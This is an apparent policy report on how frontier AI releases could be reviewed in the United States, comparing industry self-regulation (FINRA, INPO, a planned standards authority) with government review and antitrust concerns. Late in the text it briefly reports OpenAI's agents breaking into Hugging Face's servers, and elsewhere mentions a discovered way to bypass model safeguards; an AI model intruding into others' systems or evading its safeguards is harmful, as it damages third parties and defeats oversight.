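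The records had gaps because brokers can ask arbitrators to erase complaints. *Deleting Misconduct* (2021), by Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob, found that brokers who had complaints erased were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct, so investors could have used the erased complaints as warnings. FINRA tightened the procedure in 2023, with the SEC's approval.

An overseer can be lax too. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that neither FINRA nor the SEC routinely checked whether FINRA's rules had worked. The SEC also failed to uncover Bernard Madoff's fraud despite receiving detailed complaints about him for years.

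These findings show that FINRA leaves many repeat offenders in business, but they don't show that a government agency would do better, because no agency polices a comparable set of brokers. They also depend on FINRA publishing the histories of individual brokers. Outsiders could judge an AI standards body this way only if it published its results for individual models, including those that failed.

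### The nuclear industry's precedent

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a better example for defenders of self-regulation. American electricity companies founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States is a member. Teams of INPO staff and engineers from other plants visit each site about every two years and grade it.

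Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), explained how INPO used its grades to put pressure on badly run plants without publishing them. Its president revealed the grades to the chief executives at a private meeting, where the head of a badly run plant had to face colleagues whose own businesses could suffer from an accident there. American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% in the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO was only partly responsible for these improvements, since the federal regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and electricity markets later rewarded reliable plants.

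Several conditions helped INPO:

- An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, so each company had a reason to care about the others' safety.
- Most of the companies were regional monopolies. They could share what they knew without helping a competitor.
- The industry's mutual insurer required membership and took the grades into account when setting premiums.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut down any reactor.

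The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the industry's pressure on its own members depended on the regulator. INPO criticised the plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the Commission shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner a severe letter, and the company's top executives soon left.

AI developers meet the first condition to some extent, since an accident involving one company's model can bring calls for rules on all of them, but they don't meet the second because they compete for the same customers and guard their methods. INPO's secrecy encourages plant managers to be frank, but it would also be hard to copy, because a body meant to reassure the public about a model can't share its verdicts only with chief executives.

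### How the government dropped out of the plan

The developers already had a joint organisation. Google's 2023 announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, introduced an industry body through which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would advance safety research and technical evaluations. The Forum describes its work as identifying best practices and supporting standards, advancing research, and helping organisations share information, none of which involves passing or failing a member's model.

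Hassabis's proposal briefly seemed likely to produce something stronger. On 20 July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with the industry's input. Three days later, Nguyen and colleagues wrote that the administration and the industry could soon converge on a regulator like FINRA.

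The White House drafted an executive order, but it failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). A Chinese summary of the same reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved.

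OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on Hassabis's idea, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

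Most public information about the Authority comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. They said it would support outside testing before deployment, set rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group was still debating whether the Authority should test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, had the resources for the job and wanted to supplement its tests, but they hadn't settled how to divide the work. The group was also considering candidates for chief executive and other posts.

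By early December 2026, there was still no credible report that the Authority had launched, had a budget, or had members beyond the three companies behind it. 李 reports that the membership rules were undecided and that the planners didn't expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many open-source developers, although the standards could cover their models later. Stan notes that nobody had set out the Authority's enforcement powers.

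| | FINRA | INPO | Hassabis's plan | The Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to join | Nearly all brokers, by law | Reactor operators, in practice, through their insurer | Nobody at first; later, frontier models must pass before US deployment | Undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Poor grades, higher premiums, pressure from other chief executives | Exclusion from the US market, at the later stage | Not set out |
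| Government's part | The SEC approves rules and hears appeals | A separate regulator can shut down a reactor | Federal oversight by an unnamed agency | None |

### The White House Accord

Five days after the report on the Authority, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the text that Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces, each company promises four layers of control:

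- It monitors its models during training and deployment for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure that they don't break into computer systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

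The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. But the Accord doesn't create a shared body to review releases, and it leaves each company to find its own auditor. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, a legal analysis, points out that the Accord includes no penalties, no supervising agency and no technical standards for the audits. The auditors would examine whether a company's controls work, not whether a particular model is safe to release.

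In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees a shift away from the federal reviews in the June order. In October the president created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

The Accord gained some deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the companies and announced that each would form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day. These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but the announcement doesn't describe what happens if it hasn't.

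### Self-regulation without an overseer

Critics object that the companies invoke FINRA's reputation but leave out the SEC oversight that earned it. The SEC can overrule FINRA, while a body that answers only to the companies can be as lenient as they like. The Straits Times reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel". 李 quotes someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum as saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new organisation.

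After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a shared safety code called Responsible Care. For years it had no outside inspections and no real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that its members reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies.

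Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found in 2013 that the programme had increased pollution from members' plants, after allowing for differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. But in a companion study, they found that it had greatly reduced accidents. A likely explanation is that an explosion makes the news and damages the whole industry, while a little extra pollution is hard to trace. A private AI body might likewise be good at preventing spectacular incidents, such as a model breaking into another company's systems, but do much less about a model that makes many small crimes slightly easier.

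Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends the voluntary approach by arguing that, because the companies made their commitments publicly, the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that broke them. It adds that companies can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. The Commission can act against businesses that deceive the public, so a company that promised an audit and never held one would risk legal action. But a company that hired the most lenient auditor it could find would have kept its promise. The Commission would also struggle to prove that a company's controls weren't "robust", and it would usually act only after the model was released.

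OpenAI has responded to doubts about self-policing by saying that outsiders will work inside the company. In October it said it was finalising contracts with external safety assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The week before that report, OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. A public regulator with legal powers could demand the documents and find out who was right, whereas evaluators under contract can see only what the contract allows.

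A better reply is that the private body is a first step. The three companies originally wanted federal oversight, Hassabis planned a voluntary stage from the start, and the Accord's signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law. A private Authority could spend its first years hiring staff and finding out which tests work, and Congress could then give those tests legal force. The precedents give little reason to expect a smooth transition. A federal regulator already existed when FINRA's predecessor and INPO began work. The New York Stock Exchange policed its own members for more than a century before it had a federal overseer, but Congress created the SEC only after the crash of 1929.

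Until there is a law, the Authority could borrow some of FINRA's powers by contract. Its members could agree in advance to pay fines, publish failed reviews and delay a launch when the examiners say so. But a member can usually leave such a contract. A broker that resigns from FINRA has to close, whereas a developer facing a long delay to its most valuable product might resign instead of waiting. INPO's insurer solved a similar problem by making membership a condition of cover. If insurers, cloud providers and large customers refused to deal with developers outside the Authority, resigning would become expensive for an AI company too. However, the same refusal could shut out a new competitor that the Authority's founders didn't want to admit.

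## The case for review by a government agency

The main argument for review by a government agency is that a federal statute would bind developers even when they dislike a verdict, whereas they can resign from a private standards body. If Congress granted it the power, an agency could stop a launch against the developer's will, ask a court to enforce the decision and demand the company's internal records. Voters would also have some influence over an agency that they don't have over an audit firm or the board of an industry body, since they can vote out a president whose officials approved a dangerous model or blocked a harmless one.

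Voters can only do this if they know what the officials did. In 2026 the US government delayed or suspended several models, mostly under rules that it didn't publish.

### Amodei's proposal

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a 10 June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of plane until the FAA has certified the design, and the FAA can ground the type later if it proves dangerous. Amodei wants outsiders to test the most powerful models and the government to be able to "block or deter" the release of a model that poses unacceptable risks.

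The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and automated AI research that could make the other dangers worse. A government agency could run the tests itself or authorise and inspect private organisations that run them. Amodei is therefore more concerned with the government making the final decision than with it doing the testing.

Anthropic previously supported laws requiring companies to publish their safety procedures and test results. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have missed the worst of them. Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary safety policy, where a fixed list of requirements could take up nearly all the compliance work and still leave out major risks. Amodei thinks Claude Mythos Preview has now made the dangers clear enough to justify binding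 rules.

The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay is more tentative. It would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations, provided they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Under one of its options, an agency could act against a company in four situations:

- The company hasn't completed and published the required reports or outside evaluation.
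- The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further covered models until the company fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic also suggests that lawmakers could restrain the agency by making it go to court for every penalty or by forbidding it to act on its own assessment of a model's danger.

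Forbidding the agency to use its own judgement would protect companies from an official with a grudge. But the agency then couldn't act on a danger that its experts found and the evaluator missed. The timing is also looser than the comparison with aircraft suggests, because the evaluator would review the company's latest risk report, which could be six months old, and the framework doesn't clearly require a new model to wait until that review is finished.

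Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The revenue and spending thresholds would spare most startups, so the accusation is more plausible if it concerns challengers that are already large. Officials could also use the power that Anthropic requested against the company's own products. OpenAI's plan, published eight days earlier, gives its evaluator no such power, as Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

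### Third Way's plan

Sexton (2026), of the centre-left think tank Third Way, argued in *Check Before Launch* that someone should have to decide whether each frontier model is safe to release before it launches, and that developers should not be allowed to release a model judged unsafe.

Sexton objects that the bills in Congress never require anyone to make this judgement. Under Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, a private verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. This is an emergency procedure, and a model that nobody had raised an alarm about would go on sale.

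Sexton offers two ways to fill the gap. The first is for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to make the decision. It could easily use classified information, and it sits in the same department as the officials who control exports. But agencies can take years over decisions while developers release models every few months, and a White House that controlled CAISI could interfere. The second is for licensed private verifiers to decide. They would be further from the president's control, but the developers would pay them and they would find it harder to get classified material. Sexton doesn't choose between the two. He wants trusted defenders of critical infrastructure to get models first, and he wants any decision to block a model to be temporary and reversible where possible.

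He responds to people who fear a government veto by arguing that officials can already stop a release. A statute would set conditions on that power, which officials now use without any.

### The ARI blueprint

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would have government examiners do all the reviews at first, because it thinks no healthy market of private verifiers exists yet. Its proposal, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, covers developers that have used at least 10^26 operations on a model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It also covers models used only internally.

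The examiners would check whether a developer follows its published safety framework and whether that framework meets federal minimum standards. A company could follow its framework fully and still fail because the framework was too weak. ARI would let accredited private firms help check compliance once there are enough of them, but only the government could judge whether a framework is adequate. Some of the examiners would supervise each developer continuously, as Federal Reserve staff do with the largest banks.

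Each developer would have to state in its framework the conditions under which it would stop developing or deploying a model. If the examiners and the developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough, ARI would normally have the developer halt until they settled the dispute. Senior officials could issue an emergency order, effective immediately, for dangers the standards didn't cover. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

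### The review that already exists

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier AI on 21 May 2026 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR. In the milder version he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, the central decision is which models count as "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials.

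Under the text in the Federal Register, a classified set of benchmarks for "advanced cyber capabilities" determines which models are reviewed. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would therefore not be reviewed, although biological weapons are among the main dangers in every plan described above.

Developers can ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. They can then choose those partners together with the government. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency designed the procedure. The Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, had only a consulting role.

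CAISI's agreements with developers are separate from the order, and Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, counts five. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that days after the signing, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. If so, the public lost its main source of information about federal testing just as the government was expanding that testing.

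To reassure the industry, the order also bars anyone from reading its section on model review as authorising a compulsory licence. That assurance applies only to that section, and the order leaves agencies' other legal powers unchanged. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### What officials did in June

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government had given no specific details of its national security concern, but Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way to bypass the models' safeguards.

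The order came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. These controls can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so they could apply to an online service. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing for the government's records, and its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and that nobody had used this authority to control access to an AI model before. The bureau first restored access to Mythos 5 for some "trusted partners", then lifted all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order. Sources differ on the number of days, probably because counting both the first day and the last gives 19.

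Sexton reports that the order followed a call from another company, which had found the weakness and alerted officials who hadn't taken part in earlier safety evaluations. He suspects favouritism, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but stayed on the market, and Anthropic had fallen out with the Defense Department. His evidence for the similarity is an online comparison of the two models as coding tools, which doesn't show that they were equally dangerous or that GPT-5.5 had the same weakness. But the government never explained its decision, so outsiders couldn't rule out a political motive.

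OpenAI's next model had a smoother release. Protect Democracy alleges, without first-hand knowledge, that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its newest models to government-vetted partners. De Mooy says this restricted stage lasted two weeks for GPT-5.6. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, after the government had worked closely with the company.

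These events show that the federal government can stop a model quickly and against the developer's wishes, which no audit firm or industry body could have done. However, the government acted on a tip and used a trade law, not the review that the president had ordered ten days before.

### The secret framework

Officials finished the written framework for the order's voluntary reviews by the deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House then decided to show the framework only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Fortune (2026) found that much of the industry, including smaller developers, didn't know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were. In September, more than two dozen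 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor.

Protect Democracy had requested the records on 7 August and sued on 1 September. On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold everything it had found, which came to 30 records and 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal and notes that it came despite an agreement between the two sides in September. The government did have to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list:

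- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July.
- A draft executive order of 24 May, also seven pages, is the record that the government identifies as covering its legal authority.
- The other 28 records are emails and one letter telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before its release. They run from 25 June to 17 September.

Officials were approving partners five weeks before they finished the framework and were still approving them in mid-September, so the system was in use. The government says it chose the partners from customer lists the developers had submitted in confidence. A company that isn't already a customer may therefore have little chance of early access.

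The grounds for secrecy are also odd, because the government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified national security information, even though a White House official had reportedly called it unclassified in August. The government may have classified it later, or the official may have been careless. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny, a small site that covers AI incidents and lawsuits, had found no court ruling on the refusal.

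### Opening up the rules

Secrecy undermines the argument from democracy, because voters can't punish officials for decisions they never hear about. Some secrecy is reasonable, since developers and attackers could both exploit published hacking tests. But that justifies hiding only the test questions, not the number of models reviewed or the results.

De Mooy cites export controls on encryption as a precedent. The government published the key lengths that triggered a review, so companies knew their obligations, but it kept its methods of assessment classified. An AI agency could likewise publish the kinds of capability that make a model subject to review. De Mooy would also have the government publish yearly figures on how many models it examined, how long it took and what it decided, and give prompt notice of any restriction.

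Developers can stay just below a published threshold. A threshold based on computing power is especially easy to get around, because developers can make training more efficient or add dangerous skills afterwards with little extra computing. De Mooy therefore wants to use the threshold only as a first screen, alongside direct tests of capability and checks for important changes after training.

### Limiting political discretion

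An official with broad discretion can delay a disfavoured company's release and approve a favoured company's with little scrutiny. To limit this discretion, De Mooy would set a maximum length for a review and let the developer release the model after that, unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it. Each review would end in one of a few defined decisions, with written reasons, and the developer could appeal to a different authority. Anthropic would also require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard.

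Under ARI's emergency rule, the government would have had to go to court over Fable and Mythos by the evening of Monday 15 June or let the order lapse. The suspension could still have continued while a judge considered it. Court review might also have offered only limited protection, since American judges often defer to the government on national security.

De Mooy and ARI disagree about what should happen when the reviewers haven't reached a decision. De Mooy would allow the release by default, which gives a developer a reason to delay handing over access and information. That default is safer if the clock starts only when the reviewers have everything they need. ARI would withhold the model by default, which lets an official block it by prolonging the dispute. This makes more sense where a mistake could kill many people, but it needs a court deadline for ordinary disputes as well as emergencies.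 Neither remedy would make the agency independent of the president, and the Supreme Court has strengthened the president's power to dismiss the agency's leaders.

### Expertise and cooperation

A government reviewer also needs enough skilled people. CAISI's budget is $15 million a year, which Sexton considers too little to test models reliably and systematically. He wants Congress to give it at least $100 million. ARI suggests using a national laboratory's special hiring and pay powers. ARI would bring in private verifiers later if the government had more models than it could examine.

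For now the government relies on companies to volunteer. De Mooy thinks they probably cooperate because resisting would be worse for them, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. The June order against Anthropic made refusal look risky. But informal pressure is a poor basis for safety testing, since it works only while officials are willing to apply it. A statute could specify what developers must hand over and penalise those that refused.

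Even with a statute, examiners would need the developer's help to understand a new system. The FAA had this problem with the Boeing 737 MAX. It delegated much of the certification to Boeing's own employees and understood too little about the flight-control software that contributed to crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Anthropic and ARI both propose penalties for false statements and protection for whistleblowers. These measures would make it harder for a company to hide what it knows, but they wouldn't help examiners who didn't know what to ask.

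### What public money changes

Government examiners earn a public salary and their agency is funded by taxes, so neither depends on repeat business from developers. This removes the commercial pressure that most worries critics of company-paid audits.

Developers can still lobby the people who control the agency. Congress decides its budget, and a cut attracts less attention than a public order to approve a particular model. The programme in Executive Order 14409 is "subject to the availability of appropriations". Lobbying can also favour stricter rules. Amodei writes that Anthropic intends to put "substantial financial backing" behind its policy proposals. Fees from the industry could protect the agency from budget cuts, as they do to some extent at the Food and Drug Administration, but they would make the agency financially dependent on the companies it reviews, which public funding avoids.

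The government also has interests. It buys AI for the armed forces, so an official may hesitate to fail an important supplier or may want to punish a difficult one. In the June order, the president begins by praising American "global AI dominance" and rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". An examiner who works for a president with those aims has a reason to finish quickly, even if no company has asked for a quick review.

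ARI proposes that its whole system expire after nine years unless Congress renews it following a review by the Government Accountability Office. Congress could then drop an agency that had become useless or abusive, but developers would know years in advance when to lobby against one that had become too strict.

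## The case against a central release body

Developers can lobby for strict rules as well as lenient ones if the strict rules mainly burden their rivals. A large company can afford a demanding review, and it gains if a smaller competitor can't. Sceptics of a central release body therefore worry that the profit motive could lead it to shut companies out. They also doubt that such a body would make the public much safer.

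### Rules that only incumbents can afford

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower AI development and for permission to coordinate the slowdown with rivals. Three days later, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said at Georgetown University that his "alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thinks such companies want barriers to entry that protect them from challengers, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He called this his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

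The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that established firms often want regulation because it can keep newcomers out. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could run an interstate airline in the United States. The Board admitted no new major carrier between 1938 and deregulation in 1978. It asked whether the public needed another airline, and the existing airlines could always argue that it didn't. However, incumbents would have less opportunity to argue against newcomers if a release body asked only whether a model is safe.

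A central release body can favour large companies through the expense and delay it imposes. Estimates for testing at federal research centres ran as high as $3.3 million per evaluation. That is less than 1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but about a third for one that earns $10 million. A month's wait is also harder on a company with a single product.

The newsletter AI Central describes the White House Accord as an example of incumbents writing rules to suit themselves. The Accord's four layers of control match teams and committees that the biggest developers already have. If Congress made these layers law, the signatories would already comply, while their competitors would have to build everything from scratch. CNA reported that when officials set the first deadlines on 3 December, the companies they met were the six signatories. This is good evidence of unequal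 access but weaker evidence of exclusion, since the Accord doesn't bind anyone who hasn't signed it.

Ferguson himself had called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" a month before his Georgetown remarks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He cited new models appearing nearly every week and the falling cost of building a competitive one. If the incumbents had been trying to shut out rivals, they hadn't succeeded by August. But falling costs also give the incumbents more reason to want a rule that raises costs again.

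### Who had a say

The White House framework for voluntary reviews gives sceptics their best evidence that large companies get a head start. In August, officials previewed it to a selected group of companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). Companies that have read the rules can prepare their models for the tests and plan launches around the review, while others may find out late that their models are covered. Opponents of a central body aren't the only ones who make this complaint. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which helped lead the campaign to publish the framework, wants government reviews of its own design.

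Mark Zuckerberg of Meta objected before the framework was finished. In a Financial Times article on 29 July, he called it "regulatory capture" and doubted that the leading laboratories had any interest in an open-source model succeeding, according to Il Foglio's *Zuckerberg vs Amodei* (2026). Five days earlier, Jensen Huang of Nvidia had posted a letter from about 25 companies and groups. The letter warned against "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas", according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). Nearly 200 startups in the Little Tech Association petitioned the administration not to impose blanket bans on foreign open models, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg Side With Nvidia in Escalating Battle*.

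The loudest defenders of open weights are large companies with interests of their own. Nvidia sells the chips that run downloaded models and has committed $26 billion to building open models. Meta defends open weights, but its own Muse Spark model is closed. Google also signed the letter defending open weights, though it is helping to plan the Standards Authority. Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI backed the letter later and Anthropic didn't sign.

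Zuckerberg and Huang would rely on the market rather than a central body. Their opposition reportedly helped stall an executive order for a body like FINRA. Huang said in September that safety is an engineering problem, not a legal one, and that no developer wants to release a dangerous product. According to *Уся галузь ШІ виступає за регулювання й сповільнення*, a Ukrainian report by 24 Канал, Zuckerberg thinks customers won't buy models that don't serve their interests and that the threat of lawsuits restrains developers. These pressures, like the demands of insurers and corporate buyers, do little when a customer uses a model to attack someone else, because the victim never chose the product and may be unable to prove which model the attacker used.

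Open-weight developers also face a problem that representation on the release body would not solve. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards with a little more training. A careful reviewer might therefore approve a hosted model but reject the same model as a download. That could be the right decision for safety, but it would also protect the hosted model from a free competitor. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the decision came from concern for safety or from industry influence over the reviewer.

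### Models published abroad

An American release body has little power over a developer in China. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Il Foglio describes as level with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Zuckerberg argued in his article that banning such models wouldn't be an effective solution. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, rejects release controls altogether. He argues that security comes from broad access, and he released his company's latest model openly, according to TechCentral, a South African technology site.

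*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers and governments share no standard for deciding when to publish model weights, so one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes an equivalent model after hardly any testing.

A national release body could still give people time to prepare. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. If reviewers held back an American model because it was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and a foreign developer published an equally good one ten months later, software companies would have had those months to fix the flaws. But if Kimi K3 really is level with the American models, there is now almost no delay.

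Holding back an American model might also slow its foreign imitators. US officials accuse Chinese developers of *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. A developer can't distil a model it can't access, so if the accusation is correct, foreign progress depends partly on American releases.

A rule that kept out foreign models could harm people defending against cyberattacks. AsiaOne reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese open model because closed models restricted cybersecurity work. Amodei denies that open weights necessarily favour defenders, and one incident can't settle the matter, but it does show that blocking a model has drawbacks even when the model has dangerous skills.

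Foreign governments also have little reason to help enforce rules they didn't write. China Daily, a state newspaper, called the slowdown plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. TechCentral objects that Hassabis's plan gives no African government a say in which models reach its market.

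### False assurance

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warns that a process limited to the companies gives governments "cover to appear to be doing something", TechCentral reports. He says international bodies such as the Basel banking committee worked because ignoring them brought real penalties. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" in October, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Khan wants Congress to act, so she objects to weak oversight rather than oversight itself.

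A body with a veto can mislead people if its tests are poor. Suppose 5 of every 100 models are dangerous, and reviewers catch 3 but approve the other 2 for launch. If approval makes customers careless enough to take more than 2.5 times as much risk with each model as they would have taken without a review, those 2 will do more harm than all 5 would have done.

This kind of carelessness matters most when the harm depends on the customer's trust, as when a company lets an approved AI agent run its computer systems without supervision. It matters much less for deliberate misuse, since an attacker doesn't care whether a model has passed a review. But officials could still relax their other defences.

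Supporters of open weights think problems are more likely to be found when more people can examine a model. The letter that Huang posted warns that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect", whereas any researcher can examine an open model. This is a good reason for a release body to let independent researchers retest models it has approved, but it isn't a reason to skip the review, because researchers who find a serious danger in published weights can only warn people about it.

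### Why competitors can't safely agree to wait

If several developers want more time for testing, the obvious solution is for all of them to delay. American antitrust law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It doesn't stop a company from delaying its own product, but it may apply once competitors promise each other to do so. A lawsuit would go roughly as follows:

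1. The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement. It can be informal, and a court can infer it from what the companies say and do. Similar behaviour isn't enough by itself, because rivals may slow down for separate reasons.

2. The court decides how closely to examine it. Judges condemn some agreements between competitors almost automatically, including those that fix prices or limit output. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, which weighs harm to competition against benefits. A promise to launch later looks rather like a limit on output. A shared safety test would usually get the fuller examination.

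3. The companies offer a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition led to dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. Developers who argued that racing to launch is dangerous would have the same difficulty. They would do better to argue that common tests help customers compare products.

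4. If the companies lose, they owe three times the damage they caused.

Standards bodies can be held liable when their members misuse their authority. In the 1970s, an executive at the leading maker of a boiler safety device sat on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He helped arrange an official letter that made a competitor's device seem unsafe, and his company's salespeople used it to win customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the Society liable. An AI standards body that drew its experts from developers would run a similar risk.

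The first lawsuit over an AI slowdown came within a week of Amodei's essay. Four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in California on 18 September, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and hope to represent other subscribers across the country, whose subscriptions they say will lose value. They want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026).

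The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the public replies of Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis as acceptance. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down alone or ask the government for regulation. Stan notes that they don't call the safety concerns fake in their complaint, which contains no internal documents.

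That last point could be a serious weakness. Executives who publicly agree that slower progress would be wise haven't necessarily promised to slow down. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers were harmed, in a market the FTC chairman had just called ferocious.

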